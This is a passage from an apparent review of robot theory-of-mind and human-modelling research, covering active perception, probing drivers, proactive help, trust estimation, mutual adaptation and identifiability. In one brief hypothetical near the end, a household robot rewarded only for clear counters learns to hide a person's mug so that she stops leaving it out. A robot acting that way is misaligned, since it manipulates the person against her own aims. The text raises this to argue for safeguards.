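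Belief tracking was fairly common among these architectures, but deliberately searching for information about people was rare. Seven hand-picked systems can't show how common either function was in the field as a whole.

### Choosing where to look

Six years earlier, Ognibene had helped design an extension of HAMMER that addressed active perception. Bianco and Ognibene mention it but object that it covers only a fixed set of reaching actions.

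The work began with Ognibene, Chinellato and colleagues' *Towards Contextual Action Recognition and Target Localization with Active Allocation of Attention*, in which a robot moves its gaze while watching a partner reach for something. The robot estimates both where the hand is going and where the possible targets are. Ognibene and Demiris (2013), in *Towards Active Event Recognition*, then derived the robot's gaze from a general principle. Their method uses a mixture of Kalman filters, which run in parallel so that each can assume a different target for Ana's hand. Each filter predicts where the hand will be next and corrects the prediction with every noisy measurement.

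The robot looks wherever it expects to gain the most information. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

H(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*i*) log₂ *b*(*i*)

Here *b*(*i*) is the probability the robot gives to possibility *i*. If Ana is equally likely to be reaching for the mug or the kettle, the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero if the robot is certain. The expected information gain of a glance is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the glance.

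Maximising information gain can lead a robot to point its camera somewhere HAMMER would not. Even when the mug hypothesis is ahead, the robot prefers a view in which the mug and kettle hypotheses predict different things. It can also learn about one thing by watching another. For example, if her hand disappears behind the cereal box, the robot can infer that something she wants is probably there.

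In experiments with a simulated humanoid watching a person, the method recognised actions faster and more precisely than the baseline systems. Ognibene and Demiris also found that it balanced looking for the most informative clue with monitoring the rest of the scene, without a separate rule for doing so.

Such a gaze policy is difficult to write by hand. According to the editorial *Active Vision in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the right place to look depends on what the robot has already seen, and the relevant things may be spread over time and space and not always be visible. *EASE* (2025) therefore has a robot learn to follow events without a predefined set of actions, labelled data or external rewards. The robot uses its own prediction errors and uncertainty to decide where one event ends and the next begins, and what to track. However, *EASE* deals with perceiving events, not with inferring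 what a person believes.

### Acting to see how the person reacts

Even a well-aimed camera doesn't help a robot if the person it is watching isn't doing anything informative. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) had a robot act to provoke an informative reaction. In its example, a self-driving car has to determine whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. If the car edges towards that lane, an attentive driver will probably brake or speed up, while a distracted one may carry on as before.

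The car chooses a short sequence of its own actions, *u*<sub>R</sub>, to maximise

E[H(*b*<sub>0</sub>) − H(*b*<sub>N</sub>)]

where *b*<sub>0</sub> is its present belief about the driver and *b*<sub>N</sub> is its belief after *N* steps. It calculates this as follows:

1. For each possible type of driver, it predicts the response that would serve that driver best, given the car's planned actions.
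2. It works out how its belief would change if it saw that response.
3. It averages the remaining entropy over the driver types, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each type is.
4. It adjusts its plan to lower that average, and repeats the calculation at the next time step.

Solving the full planning problem, in which information matters only as far as it helps the car drive, would take too long. Sadigh and colleagues therefore reward the car directly for gathering information and add a weighted term for its ordinary aims, such as avoiding collisions.

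In an invented example, the robot is carrying Ana's mug to the dishwasher while she talks on the phone, facing the robot. It assigns equal probability to her being attentive or distracted. If the robot walks past, she will glance at the mug with probability 0.3 if attentive and 0.2 if distracted. If it pauses and holds the mug up, the probability rises to 0.9 if she is attentive and stays at 0.2 if she is distracted.

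| | Chance that she is attentive if she glances | Chance if she doesn't | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.01 bits |
| Hold up the mug | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 bits |

Walking past gives the robot almost no information, because she would behave much the same either way. Holding up the mug lets the robot judge whether she will know where the mug went, which a line-of-sight filter can't do.

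Sadigh and colleagues tested three manoeuvres in a driving simulator: edging into the next lane, braking in front of the other car and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove the other car, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. On average, the robot car estimated the probability that the driver was attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Its estimates for both groups were more accurate when it probed the driver with these manoeuvres than when it only watched. It also backed off when it met a distracted driver, returning to its own lane or making room at the junction.

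The direction of the result is believable, but the reported certainty is implausibly high. Test statistics in the thousands are hard to get from eight people, so the analysis probably treated successive moments of the same drive as independent observations. The researchers also built the distracted driver model by hand, lowering the weight that the attentive driver model gave to avoiding collisions.

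A larger difficulty is that the method assumes a probe reveals the person's state without changing it. Holding up the mug may draw Ana's attention to it, which would be welcome in the kitchen. But Sadigh and colleagues point out that on the road, a defensive driver may become aggressive when another car keeps edging closer. They did not ask whether people accept being probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports better results than passive learning in simulated driving, but it still assumes a static human model and leaves robots that learn how people adapt to them for future work.

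Others have returned to the full planning problem. *Proactive Intention Recognition for Joint Human-Robot Search and Rescue Missions* (2019) uses Monte Carlo planning, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) applies active recognition to assistants that work with people, and *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends information gathering from one person to several.

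### When is a remark worth the interruption?

The simplest proactive help is to tell someone something they don't know. *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation* (Buehler and Weisswange, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate how new and relevant a piece of information would be to the listener, and weigh the benefit of sharing it against the downsides of communicating.

A simple version of this idea for the kitchen, with invented costs, is to speak if

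P(the information is new to Ana and she needs it) × cost of her mistake > cost of the interruption

Suppose a useless walk to the table wastes ten seconds of her time, and a remark from the robot is as annoying as losing two seconds. After the phone call, the robot estimated that she had probably noticed where the mug went. It assigned a probability of only 0.05 that she wanted the mug and was wrong about where it was. The expected loss from staying silent is half a second, so the robot stays silent. When she walks to the table, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.32. The expected loss is now 3.2 seconds, so the robot should speak.

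Favier and colleagues' planner also checks novelty and relevance, but it doesn't assign a value to how unwelcome a remark would be, and it treats Ana as either knowing a fact or not. Weighing the drawbacks of a remark allows for uncertainty about what she knows, but the designer must decide how unwelcome an interruption is, which varies between people and from moment to moment. If the designer sets that value once for everyone, it becomes another part of a fixed model.

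Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange (2021), in *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation*, extended the approach to more complex tasks, where the robot must decide what to share as well as when. *GOMA* (2024) plans speech together with physical actions, treating words as actions that change mental states. It presents this combination as new, although Favier and colleagues' 2023 planner already did this.

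### Measuring help that nobody asked for

Fetching, tidying and laying the table are harder to judge than a remark, because they change what the person does next. *Robots That Take Initiative*, published by Maithili Patel and Sonia Chernova in September 2026, sorts robots by what they know when they choose an action:

- **Level 0, reactive.** The robot knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it.
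- **Level 1, collaborative.** It knows the goal but has to predict the person's actions.
- **Level 2, unprompted.** It knows neither, and has to work out from past behaviour what would help.

The Toulouse planners belong roughly at level 1, since the designer gives them the goal. Patel and Chernova concentrate on level 2. They measure a robot's worth by comparing what happens with what would have happened in its absence:

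Δ*V* − Δ*C*

Δ*V* is the change in the value of the goals that get done, and Δ*C* is the change in the effort they take.

Researchers usually test such robots offline, by replaying a recording of someone's day and scoring the robot's predictions against it. If the robot puts Ana's cereal bowl on the wrong shelf, the rest of the recording is unchanged, as though the bowl were still in its place. Patel and Chernova built a closed-loop test, in which a simulated person reacts to the robot. It runs for several weeks in three simulated households, with routines based on crowdsourced data. In one version, a language model determines whether the person accepts a move, undoes it or takes the object somewhere else. In the other, the person follows a script, skipping whatever the robot has already done and fetching objects from wherever the robot left them.

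The paper gives its two main metrics as percentages of the actions the person would have taken alone. Net actions saved is the number of actions the robot spares the person minus the number needed to undo its mistakes. Perturbed actions are those the person has to do differently because something is in the wrong place. The paper also gives an F1 score, which combines the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of the person's actions it covered. Suppose Ana's breakfast takes ten actions. The robot does three of them correctly, moves one thing that she puts back, and leaves her bowl where she has to go and get it. It has saved a net 20% and perturbed 10%, and its F1 score is 0.43.

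| Method | F1 offline | F1, language-model user | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | n/a | 0.08 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | n/a | 0.39 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
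| Oracle | n/a | 0.62 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods that learn a person's routine and carry out the moves they predict. STREAK had the better offline score, but with the reacting user it created far more work than it saved. Each mistake put the house into a state unlike those in STREAK's training data, which led to further mistakes. Even the oracle, which has access to the person's next moves, saves only about half the actions, because people often make several moves in quick succession.

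GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) is Patel and Chernova's own method. A language model reads each day's log, divides it into goals such as a cereal breakfast, and adds or merges goals as new behaviour appears. For each goal, GAP learns which movements tend to follow one another and when. It then infers the current goal, predicts the next one, and proposes moves. It doesn't propose a move if an earlier step is missing, the time is wrong, or the person has tended to reject that placement. When the researchers trained it only on the person's own actions and the robot moves that the person had accepted, its net savings with the scripted user fell by 14.3 percentage points, so including the rejected moves in training evidently helped it handle the consequences of its mistakes.

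This makes GAP's human model adaptive. The robot revises timings and acceptance rates, which is level (b) of adaptation, and can add goals that nobody listed, which is level (c). But it doesn't represent beliefs. If it shelves Ana's bowl in an unexpected place, she is left with a false belief about where the bowl is and has to search for it. The metrics record this as a perturbed action. A robot that tracked her beliefs could have told her where the bowl was.

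The comparison shows convincingly that offline scores can mislead. It is weaker evidence that GAP would help real people, because no one has tested it with them. The same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorts GAP's goals and simulates the user's reactions. GPT-4o-mini was also the model that did so badly alone, so that result is little evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The simulated people also never take up new goals. If the robot's help gave Ana time to make an omelette instead of toast, this test would not count the omelette as a benefit.

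### A review that sorts by method

In *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics*, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2025) took a different approach from Bianco and Ognibene, grouping systems by how they compute mental states and looking for each method's weakness.

Probabilistic models describe human reasoning and track beliefs well, but a designer has to build each one for a particular problem, and it doesn't transfer to others. Learned models, which include neural networks and reinforcement learning, could in principle generalise better, but they need a lot of data, and little exists on people with false beliefs. Simulation can supply more, at least for reinforcement learning. Hybrid systems combine methods to offset these weaknesses. Hellou and colleagues count Bayesian theory of mind among them because it joins Bayesian inference to a planning model. Most hybrids have learned in simple settings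 such as two-dimensional grids, and the review found few that ran on a robot working with people.

The boundaries between the groups are loose. The review lists Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' goal inference as probabilistic, although it also combines Bayesian inference with a planner. Because the review sorts by method, it can't show which functions are missing, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the count of zero for active perception. It does support the suspicion that results depend on convenient conditions. With either the nearly perfect perception that Bianco and Ognibene criticised or the grids that Hellou and colleagues describe, the robot doesn't have to work out what is happening.

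One of the probabilistic systems in the review learned about individual people, though the 2019 table would not have shown this. Vinanzi and colleagues built a robot that had to find a sticker in one of two places and asked a person for help. Some informants pointed to the right place and others to the wrong one. The designers had fixed in advance that informants could differ in reliability, and the robot learned from these encounters how far to trust each one. It used what it learned to decide whether to follow an informant's advice and to predict what that informant would suggest next.

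## How can a robot adapt its model of a person?

When Ana walked to the kitchen table, the household robot put the probability that she wanted her mug at 0.89. That figure depended on an assumption about her habits, namely that she would go to the table first on only 10% of the mornings when she wanted the kettle. Suppose the assumption is wrong. Ana likes to pick up the newspaper before she makes tea, so she goes to the table first on 90% of those mornings. (The numbers are invented, like those in the original example.) In the original calculation, the two cases in which she wants the mug had a combined weight of 0.41. With her real habit, the probability that she wants the mug is

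0.41 / (0.41 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.48

The walk is almost no evidence of what she wants, because she would probably take it either way. A robot with the fixed model still arrives at 0.89, fetches her a mug she has no use for, and does the same the next day. Its estimate of her belief is much less affected. It gives a probability of 0.98 that she is wrong about where the mug is, and the correct figure is 0.94.

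The robot can learn the habit with a tally like the one it kept for her second coffee. The starting tally, a Beta(1, 9) distribution, stands for one kettle morning via the table and nine elsewhere, so its mean is 0.10, the same as in the fixed model. Now the robot watches ten more kettle mornings, and she goes to the table first on all of them. The tally becomes 11 to 9, with a mean of 0.55, and the same walk now gives

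0.41 / (0.41 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.60

| | Table first when she wants the kettle | Probability that she wants the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| After 10 kettle mornings, all via the table | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| After 100 kettle mornings, 90 via the table | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Ana's real habit | 0.90 | 0.48 |

This is updating at level (b), where the robot revises a parameter that describes Ana. The designer chose which habit the robot would learn and how much weight to give the initial assumption. Researchers have tried several ways of making these choices or leaving them to the robot.

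### Learning what to expect of a stranger

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, let a neural network work out from many agents what to expect of a new one. Their network, ToMnet, uses meta-learning, or learning to learn. Throughout training it meets one unfamiliar agent after another, sees some of each agent's past behaviour and has to predict what the agent will do next. It consists of three smaller networks:

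1. The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum describes how this agent tends to behave.
2. The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character description, and produces a second list for the agent's present state of mind.
3. The prediction net combines both lists with the current situation. It predicts the agent's next action, the object the agent will end up taking and the places it will pass through.

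In the kitchen, the first list might reflect Ana's habit of going to the table, and the second might reflect that she is searching for something today. After training, the connections inside the networks stay fixed and encode what ToMnet has learned about agents in general. The character description can still change with every new episode, so the model of the individual is adaptive, although no designer has decided what the numbers in that description stand for.

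The agents were simple programs moving around an 11-by-11 grid. In the first experiment, each had its own fixed probabilities for five actions: moving in one of four directions or staying put. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew the agents from different populations. In one, nearly every agent repeated a single action, while in another most agents mixed several. After one observed action, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.96 that an agent from the repetitive population will repeat it, and 0.25 for an agent from the mixed one. ToMnet's predictions came close to these exact answers, though nobody had given it the rule. In effect, it had learned how strong the initial tally should be for each population. Its predictions were worse for agents from a population other than the one it had trained on.

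In a second experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, but a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step and usually took the closest object. ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds of agent after one episode. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take something nearby next time too. A robot needs to make the same distinction to tell whether Ana likes the chipped blue mug or just uses whichever mug is at the front of the shelf.

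ToMnet also learned to predict how agents act on false beliefs. Each agent could see only the 5 by 5 squares around it and had to visit a certain square before fetching its favourite object. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If this happened out of its sight, it headed to where its favourite had been, much as Sally goes back to her basket. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others, with four past episodes of each. It correctly predicted that agents would react to swaps they could see and largely ignore the rest, although it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern was the same when the training contained no swaps. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet estimated each one's range from its past behaviour. Ana's robot could use such an estimate instead of assuming that she notices everything in her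 line of sight.

ToMnet would be hard to adapt from a grid world to a robot in a kitchen. It was given the whole grid and every action, and Bianco and Ognibene object that a physical robot does not always have this information. ToMnet also needed training data in which agents reported their beliefs at every step in order to state where an agent thought an object was, rather than just predict the agent's movements. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this method will probably not scale in its present form, since people reveal much less about their beliefs.

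Later systems have kept the basic design. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), a variant called Trait-ToM represents an agent's character by temporarily adjusting the network's connections instead of using a list of numbers. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the three networks to model teammates in teams of artificial agents.

### Learning whom to believe

If designers know which difference between people matters for a task, they can have the robot estimate only that difference. In the sticker game, the robot had to learn which informants to trust. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) based the game on an experiment with 90 children aged three to five, in which only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from tricksters.

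The robot, a Pepper, keeps a separate Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) for each person it meets. The four variables are where the informant believes the sticker is, where the informant points, where the robot believes the sticker is, and where the robot looks. All the networks have the same structure, but the robot calculates the probabilities in each one from its experience with that person.

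Each informant first plays six rounds in which the robot follows every suggestion and records whether the suggestion was correct. The robot then uses the network to decide where to look. When a consistent helper points left, the network assigns a probability of 0.65 to looking left. For a consistent trickster who does the same, the probability is 0.35, so the robot looks to the right. The robot keeps updating the network after every round.

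When the robot meets a stranger, it builds a provisional network from ten episodes. It takes five from its memories of other people and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker on the other side. It is more likely to choose recent or surprising episodes, such as a trick by someone who had always been helpful. In simulations with eight earlier informants, the robot tended to trust a newcomer if it had met mostly helpers, but not if it had met mostly tricksters. Like ToMnet, the robot uses its experience with other people to form expectations about a new one, but it uses a hand-written formula to do this.

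If an informant points to the wrong place, the robot records that the informant knew the right one and lied, even if the mistake was honest. Children need this inference to recognise a trickster, but it would be wrong about Ana if she pointed to the table because she didn't know the robot had moved her mug. After a few such mistakes, the robot would learn to distrust her, even though it had caused them. It would need to check what she could have seen before treating a wrong answer as a lie.

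*The collaborative mind* (Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick, 2021) combines trust with goal recognition. A person and a robot arrange four coloured blocks in a line according to a rule. The robot predicts which line the person is building and hands over the remaining blocks. If it has stopped trusting the person and the line breaks the rule, it explains the mistake and places the blocks itself. Because of pandemic restrictions, the researchers used simulated partners, each playing 100 rounds at a time.

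| Simulated partner | Success without trust estimation | Success with trust estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 97% |
| Succeeds 50 times, then fails 50 times | 50% | 50% |
| Fails 50 times, then succeeds 50 times | 50% | 97% |
| Succeeds half the time, in random order | 50% | 66% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 95% |

Across these partners and one more, estimating trust raised the success rate by an average of 33 percentage points. But a robot that trusted nobody would probably have done at least as well with every partner, because the failures came when the robot trusted someone who then made a mistake. The success rate does not count the benefit of leaving a competent person alone, which is the reason to estimate trust.

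Simple counting made the robot slow to adapt to the partner who started well and then kept failing. The robot began with four favourable episodes, so after 50 successes it had 54. It would have needed 55 failures to change its judgement, but the test ended after 50. One remedy is to reduce the weight of every past episode by a tenth in each new round, so that seven failures are enough. But the robot then in effect relies on only about the last ten rounds, so a short run of bad luck could also make it misjudge a good partner.

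### Learning who will give way

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had a robot estimate how willing a person is to adopt its way of doing things. In their main task, a person and the robot HERB turn a table to carry it through a door. HERB does better facing the door, because its sensor has a clear view, but the person may prefer the opposite orientation, and the table doesn't move if they keep trying to turn it in different directions.

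The model of the person has one adjustable number, the adaptability α. It is the probability that, when the person and the robot disagree, the person will switch to the robot's strategy at the next step. The robot considers five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a simplified version of the calculation, it starts by treating all five as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. If the person refuses to switch, the average falls to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the person switches at the first disagreement, the average rises to 0.75 instead.

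The robot also has to decide when to stop insisting on the better orientation. It weighs the benefit of that orientation against the time lost in disagreement, and accounts for what it would learn about α from each further disagreement. In practice, it starts by turning the table its own way and switches to the person's way once it is fairly sure the person won't adapt.

In an online study, 69 participants chose actions by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. The researchers chose a starting position that made the worse orientation look closer. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better orientation, compared with 26% of those who worked with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them (*p* = .036). People found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that never gave way (*p* = .048), and did not rate its performance worse than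 that of the preference-learning robot. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), experiments on social navigation and shared autonomy also found better team performance with comparable trust. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes the model for shared autonomy.

When a robot adapts its model of a person by adjusting one number, α, the result still depends on the parts of the model that stay fixed. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot used a model in which a person considers only the previous step. In 23% of cases, person and robot kept switching strategies at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When people returned to their original strategy, the robot had just been using it, so it inferred that they were following its lead and judged stubborn people to be adaptable. Extending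 the model to three previous steps solved the problem in this task, but the robot could not have made that change by adjusting α.

The method also assumes that the robot knows which strategy is better. HERB has good reason to insist on its strategy because it can see the door clearly. But if Ana loads the dishwasher in an order that the robot rates as inefficient, she may have a reason that its reward function doesn't include.

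### Learning a strategy without naming it

A designer may not know which trait to estimate. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had the robot discover its own description of a partner who changes from one encounter to the next. They summarise the partner's behaviour in encounter *i* as a latent strategy *z*<sup>*i*</sup>, where "latent" means that the robot can't observe it. The strategy stays the same during an encounter and then changes according to

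*z*<sup>*i*+1</sup> ~ *f*(· | *z*<sup>*i*</sup>, τ<sup>*i*</sup>)

Here τ<sup>*i*</sup> is everything the robot experienced in encounter *i*, and *f* gives the probability of each possible next strategy. Ana might wait for the robot to bring her mug tomorrow if it brought the right one today, or fetch it herself if it brought the wrong one.

The robot learns as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the last encounter into a short list of numbers, which is the robot's prediction of the partner's next strategy.
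2. A second network, the decoder, uses this list to predict what will happen in the next encounter and what reward the robot will get. Errors in this prediction improve both networks.
3. The robot chooses its actions based on the predicted strategy.
4. The training rewards the robot for its results over many encounters, so it can learn to behave in ways that lead the partner towards a convenient strategy.

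The researchers tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker did not know where the next shot would go. A blocker trained with standard reinforcement learning guarded one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots. The robot that learned strategies stopped 91%. It also earned a bonus for blocking on the left and drew 41% of shots there, compared with about a third for a version that did not account for its influence on the striker.

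That simpler version also played an expert human who followed the same rule as the striker. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard method blocked 18. The difference is encouraging but comes from one person with a very regular strategy. Xie and colleagues could not use the full version with people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot but often failed when a human shot was slightly off. The pandemic also prevented a planned study with at least ten participants.

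*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) extends the problem to several partners, or to one partner whose pattern of change varies over time. The robot must then identify the current pattern before it can predict the partner's next strategy.

A latent strategy helps predict what Ana will do, but it doesn't separate her beliefs from her goals. If the list of numbers changes after the robot moves her mug, the robot may correctly predict that she will walk to the table but have no record that she is mistaken, so it couldn't tell her about the mistake.

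### Hypotheses that the person can dispute

Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, proposes that a robot should keep explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions over many encounters. The robot treats a person's habits and preferences as evidence for these hypotheses instead of as the model itself. In Gena's notation, the update is

*m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = U(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *E*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

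where *m* is the set of hypotheses with their uncertainty, *E* is the new evidence, *s* is the robot's own state, and U is the procedure for revising the hypotheses.

In Gena's example, an assistive robot checks in on an elderly user, who hesitates and doesn't mention the day's medication. The robot considers that the user may think they have already taken it, be unsure or have forgotten, or be avoiding the subject. It politely asks whether they have taken it, then revises its confidence in each hypothesis based on the answer. A system that only records habits might instead label the user unreliable.

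Explicit hypotheses have an advantage over the lists of numbers used by ToMnet and by Xie and colleagues, because the robot can state them and the user can object. Gena considers this necessary, since a robot might attribute feelings to people that they never expressed. But the proposal does not specify how U should work. U could be anything from Bayes' rule to a language model, and most of the difficulty lies in that choice. Gena describes an implementation in progress but gives no experimental results, so the medication example only illustrates the idea.

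### How much should the designer assume?

All these methods combine some assumptions about people with some learning. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared different amounts of each in a driving simulation. The robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver is behind the robot. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, but this works only if the human makes room.

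The researchers compared three kinds of robot:

- **Structured model.** The robot assumes that the driver is trying to make progress, avoid collisions, stay in lane and drive smoothly. It learns from the driver's behaviour how much weight each of these aims has.
- **Black-box model.** A neural network learns to predict the driver's actions from data, with no assumptions about aims.
- **No model.** The robot learns by trial and error which of its own actions pay off.

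The robots with the structured and black-box models had already seen the human drive alone on an empty road. When the structured model's assumptions were correct, its robot could merge in front of the human from the start, because a driver who wants to avoid collisions will slow down for a car that moves in. The black-box robot had never seen a driver make room, so it waited for the human to pass. This meant it never collected examples of drivers making room, and more data of the same kind did not help. It caught up only when the researchers gave it examples from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model. The robot without a model needed far more data than either and performed worse.

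Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that violated the structured model's assumptions. For example, one driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The black-box model came to match the structured one in most of these cases but never outperformed it. The researchers still expect black-box models to perform better in general if they get enough of the right data. Their experiment supports using a structured model when data are scarce, but it does not show how much data a black-box model needs to do better.

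Part of the structured model's success was luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot pulled in front. This earned a high reward in the simulation because the mistake compensated for the fact that the robot planned only a short way ahead. With a real aggressive driver, this manoeuvre could be dangerous. More generally, a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better action. If the robot in the kitchen would keep out of Ana's way whether she wanted the mug or the kettle, learning which one she wants wouldn't improve what it does.

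The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, so that a robot starts with assumptions about people's aims and relies more on data as it collects more. The Beta distribution does this on a small scale, since the designer's initial tally matters less with each morning the robot observes.

### When different minds produce the same behaviour

Even unlimited data may not settle what a person thinks, which statisticians call a problem of identifiability. Suppose the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher every evening, and Ana walks to the table on half the mornings. She may always want the mug but notice only half the time that the robot has moved it. Or she may always notice, but half the time want the newspaper instead. Both explanations predict the same number of walks, so watching her for a thousand more mornings would not show which is right.

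ToMnet had the same limit. Some of the agents it modelled could not see the grid, so their preferences did not affect where they went. ToMnet could not infer those preferences from their behaviour and relied instead on its general predictions about agents. It also had trouble distinguishing agents that could see seven squares across from those that could see nine, because they behaved so similarly.

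The problem can also prevent the robot from learning Ana's habits. In the kettle example, the robot could count the kettle mornings because it eventually saw her fill the kettle. If it leaves the kitchen too early to see this, it has to guess her goal from her walk, and its faulty model attributes most of the walks to the mug. If it then adds only the probability that she wanted the kettle to the kettle tally, ten mornings raise its estimate of her habit from 0.10 to 0.22, instead of 0.55. Because the robot is learning from its own mistaken guesses, it still assigns a 79% probability to the mug.

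The robot can best distinguish between competing explanations by changing the situation so that they predict different behavior. For example, it can leave the newspaper on the sofa, where Ana can see it. She will then stop going to the table if she wanted the newspaper, but not if she was looking for her mug. Observations of each agent in several different grids helped ToMnet in a similar way. The robot can also wait to see what Ana picks up, or ask her, as Gena's robot does. Asking is quickest, but people may not answer fully or know their own habits well. If the robot would act the same way under either explanation, it can leave the question open.

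### A few mornings per person

If Ana wants the kettle only once a week, ten observations would take more than two months, and the robot would keep fetching the wrong thing during that time. It could learn faster with a weaker initial tally. Starting from 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 9 gives the same initial mean, but one morning when she wants the kettle and goes via the table raises it to 0.55. The estimate would rise just as much if she had gone to the table only that once, to answer her phone.

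How quickly a robot should adapt its model of a person depends on how much people differ from one another and how consistent each of them is. The robot can't learn either from one morning with Ana; it needs data from many households. If most people follow the same route every day, the robot should change its predictions substantially after one observation, as ToMnet did with its repetitive population. But Ana may not resemble the people in the data. ToMnet's predictions got worse with unfamiliar populations, and Vinanzi and colleagues' robot could distrust an honest stranger because other people had tricked it.

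The designer can also reduce how much the robot has to learn. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot had only one number to estimate and could act on it after a few disagreements. A large neural network trained on Ana alone would have many more numbers to estimate and would learn more slowly. But a simple model learns quickly only about the differences it includes. If Ana gives way readily in the kitchen but never at her desk, a single value of α will be somewhere in between and wrong in both places.

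### The person is adapting too

While the robot learns about Ana, she also learns about the robot. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses the term co-adaptation for this process, in which both partners change their behaviour or mental models at the same time. Data from last month may then describe how Ana treated a robot that behaved differently.

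Nikolaidis and colleagues saw this in two further experiments. In the first, 43 people repeated the table task. Those who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave in to them, but only 13% of them switched to its strategy in the second part. In the second experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to get past the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt in the table task, 79% refused again in the hallway, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

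Adaptability was therefore partly a trait that people brought with them and partly a result of what they had learned about the robot by interacting with it. To predict whether Ana will give way, the robot would need a second-order estimate of how likely she thinks the robot is to give way. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people adapt less the more they expect the robot to adapt, but they left testing this to later work.

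Giving old evidence less weight helps if Ana changes slowly, but the robot will always lag behind. A better approach, from Xie and colleagues, is to learn how a partner's next strategy depends on what the robot did last time. This also lets the robot steer people. In one of their simulations, a hidden target moved clockwise or anticlockwise around a circle, depending on where the robot had ended the previous round. The robot learned to alternate between the two directions so that the target stayed close to the robot's starting point. A household robot rewarded only for clear counters might similarly learn that Ana stops leaving her mug out after it has hidden the mug a few times. The designer therefore has to include Ana's aims in the reward, and Ana should be able to see what the robot is trying to change and reject it.

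### When no known goal fits

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals in the model, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the robot knows only two goals, making coffee and tidying, and considers them equally likely. Ana takes her mug to the desk to weigh down her bills. Each of four actions in a row has a probability of 0.1 if she is making coffee and 0.05 if she is tidying. The probability that she is making coffee is then

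0.1⁴ / (0.1⁴ + 0.05⁴) ≈ 0.94

The robot assigns coffee a probability of 94% because coffee explains the actions better than the alternative does, but each action was unlikely under both explanations.

To detect this, the robot has to check how well its best explanation predicted the actions, as well as how much better it did than the alternatives. One way is to add "something else" as a third goal. Suppose this goal has a prior of 0.02, the other two share the rest equally, and "something else" gives each of five possible actions the same probability, 0.2. The probability of "something else" rises to 0.38 after Ana's four actions, and to 0.72 after two more that fit the known goals just as poorly. At that point the robot should stop preparing coffee and either ask her or keep out of the way.

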